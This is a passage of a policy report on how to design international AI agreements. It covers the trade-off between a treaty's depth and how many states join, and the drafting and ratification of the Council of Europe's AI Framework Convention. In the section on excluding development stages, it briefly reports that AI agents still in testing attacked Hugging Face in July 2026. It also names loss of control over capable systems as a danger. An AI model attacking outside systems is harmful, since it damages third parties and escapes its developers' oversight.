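Majority voting weakens a state's power to block an agreement less than one might expect. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which the formal rules prescribed unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but the parties used one or the other in 79 per cent in practice. Governments evidently seek consensus even when they could outvote objectors.

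Once a rule exists, the state that most favors it can keep it in place if changing it requires everyone's agreement. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council imposed them, no member could lift them alone. A strict limit on AI would have the same protection if the parties could loosen it only by consensus and none of them could easily leave.

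When two governments both prefer either a strict or a weak draft to no agreement, the order of votes can also decide which draft passes. If the strict draft comes up first, the reluctant government can safely veto it, because it knows the other will then settle for the weak one. If the weak draft comes up first, the ambitious government can veto it, and the strict draft then passes. A chair who wants the strict draft should therefore put the weak one to a vote first. This works only if the reluctant government does prefer the strict draft to no agreement and neither side can make a believable final offer.

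### Why large coalitions tend to fall apart

Underdal's law concerns what states will adopt, while the economist Scott Barrett asked in 1994 which states would stay in a treaty. Since nobody can force a government to remain, he looked for self-enforcing agreements, meaning those that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simplified version of the model, there are 20 identical states. A state that exercises restraint loses 10 and gives each of the 20, including itself, a benefit of 4. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 6. Two states acting together receive 8 each but lose 10, so they don't act. Three receive 12 each and lose 10, for a net gain of 2. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop as well and the leaver loses its net gain, so a group of three is stable.

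A fourth member would receive 16 and pay 10, for a net gain of 6. If it left, the other three would carry on and it would receive 12 without paying, so it leaves. The coalition stays at three members, although each of the 20 would gain 70 if they all took part.

If the benefit falls from 4 to 0.51, nineteen members would receive only 9.69 each, less than the cost, so the agreement needs all 20. Everyone stays because any departure would end it, but each state gains just 0.2. This large coalition holds together only because there is so little to gain from it. In this sense, stable agreements tend to be small or to achieve little.

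The result is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because Barrett's model assumes identical states, while the United States and China dominate frontier training. If only those two states matter, a coalition of two includes every state it needs, and either one's departure would end it. This reasoning does not extend to a rule that needs dozens of governments. Barrett's model also assumes that members notice at once when another stops complying, which they might not if it trained an AI system in secret.

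Later theory has weakened the conclusion further. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* drops the assumption that members do everything that would serve the group. If they cooperate only in part, a small coalition can grow into a large one. In this model, broad, shallow agreements end sooner than narrow, deep ones but leave countries better off overall. This is a theoretical argument for accepting a modest agreement, at least where the harm builds up slowly enough to allow a second attempt.

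### What high compliance hides

Defenders of modest agreements can point out that states mostly keep their promises. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this record that treaties need little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, limited capacity or social and economic changes that governments could not control.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record of high compliance but rejected the conclusion drawn from it, because high compliance may mean only that a treaty required little. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its music budget, and rehearsals with it. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes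 that rehearsals are useless, but her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose the treaties they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

Their tariff model shows why deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats for a short-term gain, the other restores its own tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. But as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the values chosen for the model, even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

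The history of arms control partly fits this argument. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The far more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had the most violations, including a Japanese cruiser 20 per cent heavier than announced. But the strategic arms treaty at the end of the Cold War cut warheads by 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked. The reply is plausible, but claims about what states would have done without a treaty are hard to test.

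The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the hardest case to classify. It is often cited as proof that a treaty can be both strict and nearly universal. Downs and colleagues cite studies, including Barrett's, which suggest that most of the cuts it required were ones polluters were ready to make anyway. Both views can be right about different years, because the commitments grew. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out entirely and set up a fund for poorer members.

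Even if every signatory of a voluntary AI declaration reports that it has complied, negotiators learn almost nothing about whether those states would keep a promise that required them to give something up.

### Letting states promise different things

All these arguments weaken if the parties may take on different duties. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the trade-off to an assumption earlier authors had seldom examined, that all members set their policy at the same level.

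If members choose one common level of commitment by majority vote, admitting more reluctant states loosens the rule for everyone. Among eleven states ranked from most to least willing, the sixth state's preference wins if all of them join. If only the five most willing join, the third state's preference wins, which is stricter.

If two states want strict limits and a third does not, the two have no reason to relax their own limits to bring it in. The third wants freedom for itself and would gain nothing if the others polluted more. All three can be better off if the two accept strict limits and the third accepts a mild one.

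In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a policy level for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. The proposer offers each of the others just enough to make it sign and comply. In one example, four states would each pollute 1 unit and a fifth would pollute 2 if there were no treaty, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|
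| Proposing state | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Most members also make deeper cuts under the wider treaty. The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others value that so much that three of them cut theirs by 89 per cent in return.

The drawback in this example is that the willing states carry most of the burden, and the reluctant state would be even better off if it stayed out while they restrained themselves. The model rules this out by assuming that the agreement starts only if every invited state accepts. Gilligan calls this a limitation and does not claim that the model covers bargaining in general. In real negotiations, the willing states would have to make some of their own restraint conditional on the reluctant state joining.

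Governments may also refuse duties because they are unequal. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, also describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A single text offers every state the same incentives, however hard it is for that state to comply, while tailored bilateral deals avoid this but require much more negotiating.

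Unequal duties suit some clauses of an AI agreement much better than others. On company regulation, the EU could promise full audits and the United States only incident reports, and neither would become less secure. The Council of Europe's treaty has a little of this flexibility because it lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. But it has no exchange in which willing states promise more because a reluctant state has promised something.

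Gilligan's states care about total pollution and are indifferent to whether a rival gets ahead. In negotiating a limit on frontier training, the United States and China may care about who gets ahead because they are military competitors. Each could reject a treaty that lets the other train larger models, even if the treaty would make both safer. Negotiators could more easily give the two countries different starting dates, reporting duties or benefits than different ceilings on training.

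### The record of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to all states. They recorded whether each text had certain features, such as numerical targets or monitoring, and how many states had ratified it by 2006. They then compared ratifications, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. The table gives the difference each feature made, compared with an otherwise similar treaty without it.

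| Feature | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

Precise targets discourage states from joining a treaty, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement do not. Help with the costs attracts many more members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not always have to weaken a treaty to get others to join.

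They also found that requiring unanimity in a treaty's main decision-making body, which gives each member a veto over later decisions, had no significant effect on how many states joined. Negotiators who offer a hesitant state a formal veto inside a new AI body may therefore be making a large concession that does little to persuade it to join, although a great power could value the veto more than the average state does.

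The study examines treaties only after bargaining has ended, so it misses treaties that were never written and clauses that negotiators removed to keep a blocking state in the talks. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this and think they probably underestimate how much specific duties deter states. They also concede that the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be mostly nominal. A yearly report on wetlands is much less intrusive than foreign inspectors in a data centre, so the finding on monitoring may not apply to AI.

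The third weakness, and the most serious here, is that the study counts every ratification equally. The Kyoto Protocol did better than the model predicted, with 109 ratifications against an expected 64, but the United States did not ratify it. The treaty therefore succeeded by number of states while leaving out a large share of emissions. The main results held when the study ran its model separately for groups such as the richest and the most populous countries, but that is still little evidence about the one or two states that a particular treaty cannot do without.

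The very large effect of assistance should also be interpreted cautiously, because it was strongest among the poorest countries, which cannot block an AI agreement. Offering shared computing power or training might bring in a hundred governments without persuading the United States. It could still help persuade China, which has asked for such support on behalf of developing countries.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that wider participation weakens commitments in the first agreement among a group of states, because a larger group has more varied preferences. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI agreements work the same way, wider participation will weaken commitments most in the first treaty, and negotiators should not judge what later treaties can achieve by what they could get in the first.

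On balance, the evidence supports Underdal's argument in the case of a first agreement that imposes one precise duty on all parties. It gives much less support to the idea that every added member or monitoring clause must weaken a treaty.

### Depth and breadth in an AI agreement

A single number can determine how strict a treaty on AI training is. Most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A lower threshold covers more models. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, and the EU's AI Act uses the highest of these figures to identify models with systemic risk. A government that says it supports "a compute threshold" has therefore said very little about how strict a treaty it would accept.

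Cihon and colleagues argued in 2020 that a single, central AI institution would find it hardest to escape the trade-off between strong commitments and wide participation. It would probably have to keep its membership small to make strong demands, or accept weak powers to admit everyone. A powerful state may also reject a large package because it dislikes one part of it.

One alternative they discuss is to split the package. Military AI could have separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, on liability and on limits to their use, so that a major power could ratify some of them. They cite as a precedent the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a US-led group that obtained climate commitments from countries with no obligations under Kyoto. Those commitments were not binding, so the precedent is better evidence for wider participation than for stronger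 commitments.

Splitting an agreement into parts that states can ratify separately risks producing a set of shallow treaties, each with high compliance, because each state may ratify only the parts that require it to give up nothing. Negotiators can reduce this risk by tying a part the blocking state wants to a part it would otherwise skip.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, one state that can block an AI agreement carries out 70 per cent of the regulated activity, close to the American share of AI compute. The other states willing to join account for 25 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent stays outside the agreement in any case.

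The agreement's effect is the share of activity it covers, multiplied by its depth and its compliance rate. Depth runs from 0, where nobody changes anything, to 1, where members do all that the problem requires. If the blocking state is outside, the effect falls by a further 30 per cent because some of the restricted activity moves there.

The other states can write a strong text with a depth of 0.8 and expect 90 per cent compliance from one another, or a weak text with a depth of 0.2 that the blocking state would join. The example assumes 70 per cent compliance with the weak text because the blocking state, its largest member, never wanted the duty.

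| Outcome | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strong text, blocking state outside | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| Weak text, blocking state inside | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.133 |
| Weak text, blocking state signs but never ratifies | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.0245 |

The weak text comes out only slightly ahead, because it has almost four times the coverage but a quarter of the depth. The two texts would be equal if the weak text's depth were about 0.19, which is 0.126 / (0.95 × 0.7). If the blocking state bargains the depth down from 0.20 to 0.18, the others do better without that state.

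The comparison changes if the blocking state might sign but not ratify. Without its ratification, the others are left with a weak text that covers a quarter of the activity and achieves less than a fifth of what the strong text would have. Let p be the probability that the state ratifies. The concession is worthwhile only if p × 0.133 + (1 − p) × 0.0245 is greater than 0.126, which requires p to be above about 94 per cent. Few negotiators could be that confident of approval by the US Senate.

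Small changes in the guesses change these thresholds a lot. Raising the weak text's depth to 0.3 would lower the necessary probability from 94 to about 55 per cent. The assumption about displaced activity matters as much. If displacement removed less than about 26 per cent of the effect, the strong text would be the better choice even if ratification were certain.

Compliance is the most doubtful guess. If Downs and colleagues are right that states readily obey shallow treaties, compliance with the weak text should be higher than 70 per cent. At 90 per cent, the text's effect rises to 0.171, and the blocking state needs to be only about 68 per cent likely to ratify. These figures hold only if the text's depth is really 0.2. States often comply easily because a text asks for less than it seems to, in which case its depth is lower too. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which examines the world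 trade system, distinguishes the cooperation members promise from their actual cooperation. Depth multiplied by compliance represents actual cooperation here, so a negotiator who raises the estimate for one should check whether the estimate for the other still holds.

With the same numbers, unequal duties could have a clearly larger effect than either of the other texts. Suppose the willing states accept the strong duty and the blocking state accepts the weak one. Even if the full 30 per cent deduction still applies to the willing states' part, they contribute 0.126 and the blocking state contributes 0.70 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098, for a total effect of 0.224.

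It also removes most of the ratification risk. If the blocking state never ratifies, the willing states still have their strong text, worth 0.126, and have lost only time. The option works only if the willing states accept a duty four times as deep as the one on their largest competitor. Negotiators should find out whether those states' companies and legislatures would accept this before offering it.

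### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the agreement stays fixed, but real treaties change. If the parties doubled the depth of the weak text after five years, its effect would rise to 0.266, and its average over ten years would be about 0.2. This favours the weak text only if the treaty can be strengthened. Under a consensus rule, the blocking state could veto every later improvement once it had joined. The 1985 ozone convention avoided this by allowing three-quarters of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment if consensus failed, although adopting an amendment does not oblige a state to ratify it.

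AI agreements can also weaken while their text stays the same. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Some of the proposals surveyed by Scholefield and colleagues call for a review at least once a year, and others for revisions every few months. The depth of a weak agreement that needs every party's consent for each revision would start at 0.2 and decline.

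Officials generally learn more when the blocking state joins the agreement. They find out which duties work by exchanging incident reports and test methods, and this exchange is more useful if the state with most of the systems takes part. A weak text that requires it is therefore worth more than its score, though officials learn little from a text that contains only principles.

The effect on norms is harder to assess. A duty that many governments practise can become the standard by which voters and courts judge the rest, and a precise duty makes a better standard than a vague one, which is a reason to prefer the strong text. A weak text signed by every major power has more prestige, but a government can cite its signature as proof that it is already doing enough. For rules on how governments themselves use AI, where each state's restraint protects its own residents, a clear standard's influence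 probably matters more than one additional signature.

Wider participation also slows negotiations. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 produced cuts of 38 per cent among 125 parties, but it took 91 months. Large groups can therefore agree on substantial commitments, but they may take years to do so. An AI negotiation of that length would span several generations of models, so the delay is a reason to prefer a smaller group.

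The formula's largest omission is harm that a single defector can cause. It assumes that covering half the activity does half the good, which is reasonable for biased decisions about welfare claims, where each system harms the people it judges. The assumption is wrong for a danger such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a very capable system, because one developer outside the rules may be enough to cause it. The strong text without the blocking state would then achieve little beyond delay. The weak text would do no better if its duty did not stop the dangerous activity, however many states had signed. Against such a danger, 0.126 and 0.133 may both represent almost no benefit, and negotiators would do better to drop other clauses and use their concessions to get every capable state to accept one duty in full.

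## Narrowing what the agreement covers

A state that rejects a duty may object to only part of what it covers. For example, a government might be willing to test its own welfare software for bias but unwilling to make private employers test their hiring software. Negotiators can then keep the duty just as strict but apply it to fewer actors, systems or uses. This works best when the part the reluctant state most wants to exclude is one the other states can do without.

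### Six ways to narrow scope

| Method | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude actors, such as companies | The full duty for everyone else | The excluded actors can do the same harm, and work may move to them |
| Exclude uses, such as national security | The duty for the same actors in their other work | Governments can stretch the label, and one system may serve both uses |
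| Exclude stages, such as research before release | Freedom to experiment | Harm during development and testing |
| Let each state opt in or out | One text for states with different policies | Parties have different duties, and many may choose the lighter one |
| Set the goal and leave the means to each state | Some duty for every party | A weak measure may count as compliance |
| Allow reservations | The membership of a state with one specific problem | Each state may remove a different piece |

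A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. States may generally make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. A carve-out releases every party from a duty, including those that never objected to it, whereas a reservation is meant to release only the state that makes it.

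How much protection an agreement loses by excluding a stage depends on when the harm occurs. Biased welfare software hurts people once an agency uses it, so rules that begin at release lose little protection. For the most capable models, the loss could be large. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, and an agreement that began at release might not have covered them.

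### What Article 3 covers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI uses all six methods, most of them in Article 3. Each party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other private actors, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to them or "by taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its approach when it signs or ratifies, and may change that declaration at any time.

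A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, although it should still conduct them consistently with international law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The table below applies these rules to one technology, facial recognition.

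| Who uses it, and for what | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| City police looking for a burglar | Yes |
| A security company that the city has hired | Yes |
| A supermarket looking for shoplifters | The state must address the risks but chooses how |
| An intelligence service following a suspected spy | The state need not apply it |
| An army identifying enemy soldiers | No |
| A public university testing an unreleased version on stock photographs | No |
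| The same university testing it on passers-by | Probably |

According to an explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the security exception applies to an activity only to the extent that it relates to national security. The treaty still covers a system's other uses, as well as ordinary police work. Courts and governments may use the report to understand the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

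The same report gives parties leeway on companies, since they do not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on administrative or voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite an industry code of conduct, but it would have to argue that the code addressed the risks. The drafters expected governments that took this approach to develop it over time.

Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states. A federal state may limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, as long as the treaty still applies to the central government. The central government must then inform the constituent states of the treaty's provisions on matters they control, give a favourable opinion of those provisions and encourage the states to act on them. American states and cities run most of the country's policing and many of its welfare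 offices, so this reservation could exempt the city police in the first row of the table from the treaty.

### The dispute over companies

The European Commission, negotiating for all 27 EU governments, wanted the treaty to follow the AI Act, which sets duties for companies as well as public bodies. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people for a study of the talks, reports that Commission officials wanted the treaty at least to make clear that companies have responsibilities, even if each government could decide how to implement them. But the Commission and governments such as Germany, France and Spain cared more about broad participation, which probably limited how hard the Commission could push for this.

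American officials wanted democracies to agree on what governments should and should not do with AI, and thought such an agreement would help in the rivalry with China. They could accept duties on federal agencies and government contractors, but not on other companies. Congress had already authorised the executive branch to set terms for companies that develop or use AI on the government's behalf.

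The EU wanted companies covered unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted them excluded unless a state opted in. Either default would have let each government decide whether its companies were covered. The United States, for example, could have signed the EU's version and immediately exempted its own companies.

The default still mattered. Under an opt-out, the United States would have had to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty, and Hoxtell notes that the final text spared it this political inconvenience. The default also decides the outcome for governments that never choose. If a country's small digital ministry filed no paperwork, an opt-out would have covered its companies, while an opt-in would have left them out.

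The talks stalled at a meeting in Strasbourg in late January 2024, less than two months before the deadline for a text. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Only the United Kingdom had a vote, as a member of the Council of Europe, while the other four were observers.

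Companies said little in the negotiations. Hoxtell reports that their representatives realised early that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them, and that far fewer attended after a working draft came out in July 2023. The limits of presidential power may therefore have shaped the American position more than lobbying in Strasbourg did, though companies could also have lobbied in Washington.

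Outsiders cannot easily check this account. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) reviewed the public records and found that the documents from ten plenary meetings do not show what individual governments wanted. The smaller group that drafted the text met in confidence. Outsiders therefore know each side's position mostly from interviews and leaks.

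Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national legislators that advises the Council of Europe's governments. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the drafting group reached the final compromise on the treaty's scope at the very last stage, so the plenary, which included civil society, had no time for meaningful debate.

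Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in, and in practice it gave the United States what it needed. Legally, the text lies between the two models. Under a pure opt-in, a government that said nothing would have no duty concerning companies, whereas Article 3 requires each party to address the risks from companies and declare how it will do so. The Commission had argued for the declaration.

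### The dispute over national security

It was the EU side that blocked the treaty from covering national security uses of AI. American officials wanted them covered, and Hoxtell gives two reasons. They expected the treaty to become a global standard and did not want democracies to use national security as an excuse to ignore it. They also thought that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would be unable to join a treaty that regulated their security services.

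The Commission could not agree to this. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military purposes but did not explicitly exclude national security. EU governments objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. The final AI Act excluded military, defence and national security uses, and EU governments gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty talks. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position.

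This limit was firmer than the American one on companies. The US Congress could have passed a law on AI companies during the talks. Changing Article 4(2) would have required all the EU's governments to agree on a new text and ratify it.

The EU would have accepted duties on companies but not on security agencies, and the United States would have accepted the reverse. Their positions therefore overlapped only on governments' use of AI outside national security, which the treaty fully covers.

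Negotiators could have handled security as they handled companies, by asking each party to declare whether it would apply the treaty to its security agencies. The EU's governments could have declined, and the United States could have accepted the duty it was recommending to others. Its choice would also have shown how much it wanted that duty. Article 3 lets a party apply the treaty to its security agencies but doesn't require it to declare whether it will.

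Article 31 partly addresses the worry about China. It restricts who can join the convention, which people often describe as open to all countries. A country that is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. Any party could therefore keep China out, but the United States would have this veto only if it ratified.

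The carve-out also affects what governments will discuss after the treaty enters into force. At a Conference of the Parties, they will review how they carry out the treaty and recommend how to interpret it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) bars the Commission from discussing security uses of AI at those meetings or taking any position on them. (The Council of the European Union, where the EU's governments take decisions, is separate from the Council of Europe.) If the EU, the treaty's largest member, will not discuss the subject, the other parties will find it hard to agree on how far the carve-out reaches.

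### Was it a good compromise?

The case for narrowing the agreement begins with the choice of a framework convention, a treaty of broad principles that leaves the details to each state. Stoyanova summarises three reasons for this choice from the Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study: detailed legal duties for AI might be premature, more states would agree to a general text, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that effective rules on AI had to be binding but flexible enough for states to adapt them to their own law.

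Defenders can also point to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which is still in use. An official of the organisation says it has lasted because it relies on principles instead of particular technologies. Hoxtell adds that a flexible treaty gives countries with no AI rules an affordable place to start. The AI treaty still obliges governments to assess risks and to let people challenge decisions that AI systems make about them. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract wording does not necessarily weaken its obligations, because human rights law can help define what they require.

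Civil society groups disagreed. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, said leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal", and other critics argued that most of the risks AI poses to human rights come from how companies design and use it. *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (Lamont, 2024) quotes a widely endorsed open letter, which warned of a text that would give individuals "little meaningful protection".

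The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" in a draft opinion that Ævarsdóttir prepared in April 2024. Each government decides how to deal with companies, so nobody can tell from the treaty alone what a company in a given country must do. The committee also noted that the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors.

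Article 3 partly answers the committee's complaint, because it bars parties from using their choice on companies to limit their existing human rights obligations. All 46 members of the Council of Europe are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so they must still protect people from abuse by private actors, whatever they declare. The United States, Canada and Japan, which asked for the loophole, are not parties to that convention, so the loophole is widest for them.

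The committee proposed a stricter security clause, which would have let a party restrict the treaty only for activities that were necessary to protect national security or defence and were conducted in line with international law. The final text requires only that an activity be related to national security. The committee also wanted to delete the separate exclusion for defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024 without either change.

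Governments can undo the concession on companies much more easily than the one on security. A party can extend the treaty to its companies by submitting a new declaration, without anyone else's consent, though it can reverse that decision the same way. To remove the security carve-out, the parties would have to amend Article 3, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If a reluctant state would accept either an optional provision or a permanent carve-out, negotiators should usually offer the optional provision.

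The concession on companies kept a minimum duty in place and required governments to state their choice. The Commission probably could not have obtained much more without losing several of the countries it wanted in the treaty. The security carve-out is harder to defend, because intelligence services are among the public bodies most likely to use AI against people's rights, and the treaty does not require governments to report on them.

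After these exclusions, the treaty required little of the two parties that dominated the talks. The EU could comply through the AI Act. For the United States, the treaty mainly covered federal agencies' use of AI outside national security, and an executive order by President Biden already regulated that use. President Trump has since revoked that order.

If the United States had ratified the treaty and it had entered into force before then, the new administration would have had to keep some protection in place. A commitment that requires no change from one government can therefore constrain its successor, but only once the treaty is in force. But the constraint would have been weak, because any party can leave the Framework Convention with three to four months' notice.

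### Who has joined

At the treaty's signing ceremony in September 2024, the Council of Europe's secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, the news site Eunews reported. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The page listed 21 signatories, of which 15 were members of the Council of Europe. The others were the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

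The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) also found, using the Council of Europe's table of ratifications, that in September the treaty was still four short of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed the treaty, and France had not signed separately because the EU signed for its members. Some websites report otherwise, including an update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, which claims that all three had ratified and that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

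The EU took almost a year to ratify the convention. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a vote of approval on 11 March 2026. The EU's governments agreed in April, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova.

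The EU's governments also decided that only the EU should become a party, because the treaty overlaps heavily with EU law. The 27 EU member states will therefore not ratify separately, at least for now. The EU's ratification would count toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU isn't a member. Those three must come from the Council's 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

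The pool of possible ratifiers is therefore smaller than the Council of Europe's membership of 46, although the fourth missing ratification could come from a country outside Europe, such as Canada or Japan.

A two-year wait for entry into force is not unusually long. The cybercrime convention had the same threshold and took from November 2001 to July 2004. If all four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the AI treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, having taken about as long.

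Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules, which take time. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop common expectations of what the treaty requires, and they already get the reputational benefit of signing. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio discusses, calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but for now mainly expresses support for a principle.

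Voting rights could cause another dispute. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the first five parties were the EU and four small countries, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. The parties must adopt the conference's rules by consensus within a year of entry into force, so any party could block this arrangement. If one did, the EU's governments want the Commission to propose that member states join individually.

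Only three signatories had filed declarations by late October. The declarations on companies differ in how much they promise:

| Party | Date | Declaration on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, at signature | Will apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to private actors |
| Ukraine | May 2025, at signature | Will take other appropriate measures |
| EU | May 2026, at ratification | Will apply the main principles and obligations through the AI Act |

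Norway made the broadest promise, although it has not ratified and so is not yet bound by it. The EU's declaration adds little to what European companies already have to do. Ukraine's mostly repeats the words of Article 3 and names no measures. The other parties therefore learn from a required declaration which option a government has chosen, but not necessarily what it will do. More detail should come in the reports that parties must file within two years of joining.

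The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify before they declare anything. None of the 21 had used the reservation for federal states.

All five countries that threatened in January 2024 not to sign eventually signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. None of the five had ratified by late October 2026. The only party to ratify by then had argued against their demand. But the concession can't explain the whole delay, because Norway, Switzerland and Iceland had not ratified either.

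Lamont doubted as early as March 2024 that the US Senate would approve a major new human rights treaty. The Senate did approve the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2006, but that treaty mainly helps police forces cooperate. A government delegate to the AI talks told Hoxtell that American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump. A later president could still submit the AI treaty to the Senate, since the American signature stands.

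## Choosing the legal force and the wording

The Council of Europe's AI treaty binds only the parties that ratify it, and by late October 2026 only the EU had done so. A political declaration would have applied to every signatory from the first day, but without the force of law. When negotiators can't agree on which to write, they often postpone the choice or use wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

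### Four forms of agreement

| Form | Why negotiators choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty | They can write their own rules on joining, voting and entry into force | Each state must ratify it, which can take years |
| Protocol (a treaty attached to an existing one) | It comes with members, meetings and staff | The parent treaty's voting rule usually applies |
| Political declaration | It takes effect at once, and a president can usually approve it alone | A new government can drop it without breaking the law |
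| Mixed text, with binding and non-binding parts | A state can accept binding force where its own law allows | States may move every costly duty into the non-binding part |

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) calls an agreement hard law if it is binding and precise and gives a court or other body the authority to interpret it. An agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of these counts. By this measure, the Council of Europe's treaty is fairly soft even though it binds its parties, because its duties are general and it has no court. Hard law makes promises more believable because breaking them has worse consequences for a state. Soft law is quicker to negotiate and intrudes less on national sovereignty. It also suits subjects whose consequences nobody can predict, since states can try a rule before they commit to it.

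Kal Raustiala argues in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) that a text either binds states or doesn't, with no degrees of legal force in between. He distinguishes legal force from an agreement's substance (how much states commit to do) and its structure (the arrangements for monitoring and penalties). Governments trade these against one another, so a state that accepts a binding agreement may demand weaker duties or fewer inspections in return. A non-binding pledge can therefore be more demanding than a treaty. In 1987, for example, the countries around the North Sea promised in a non-binding declaration to cut several kinds of pollution by about half, which went further than their binding conventions.

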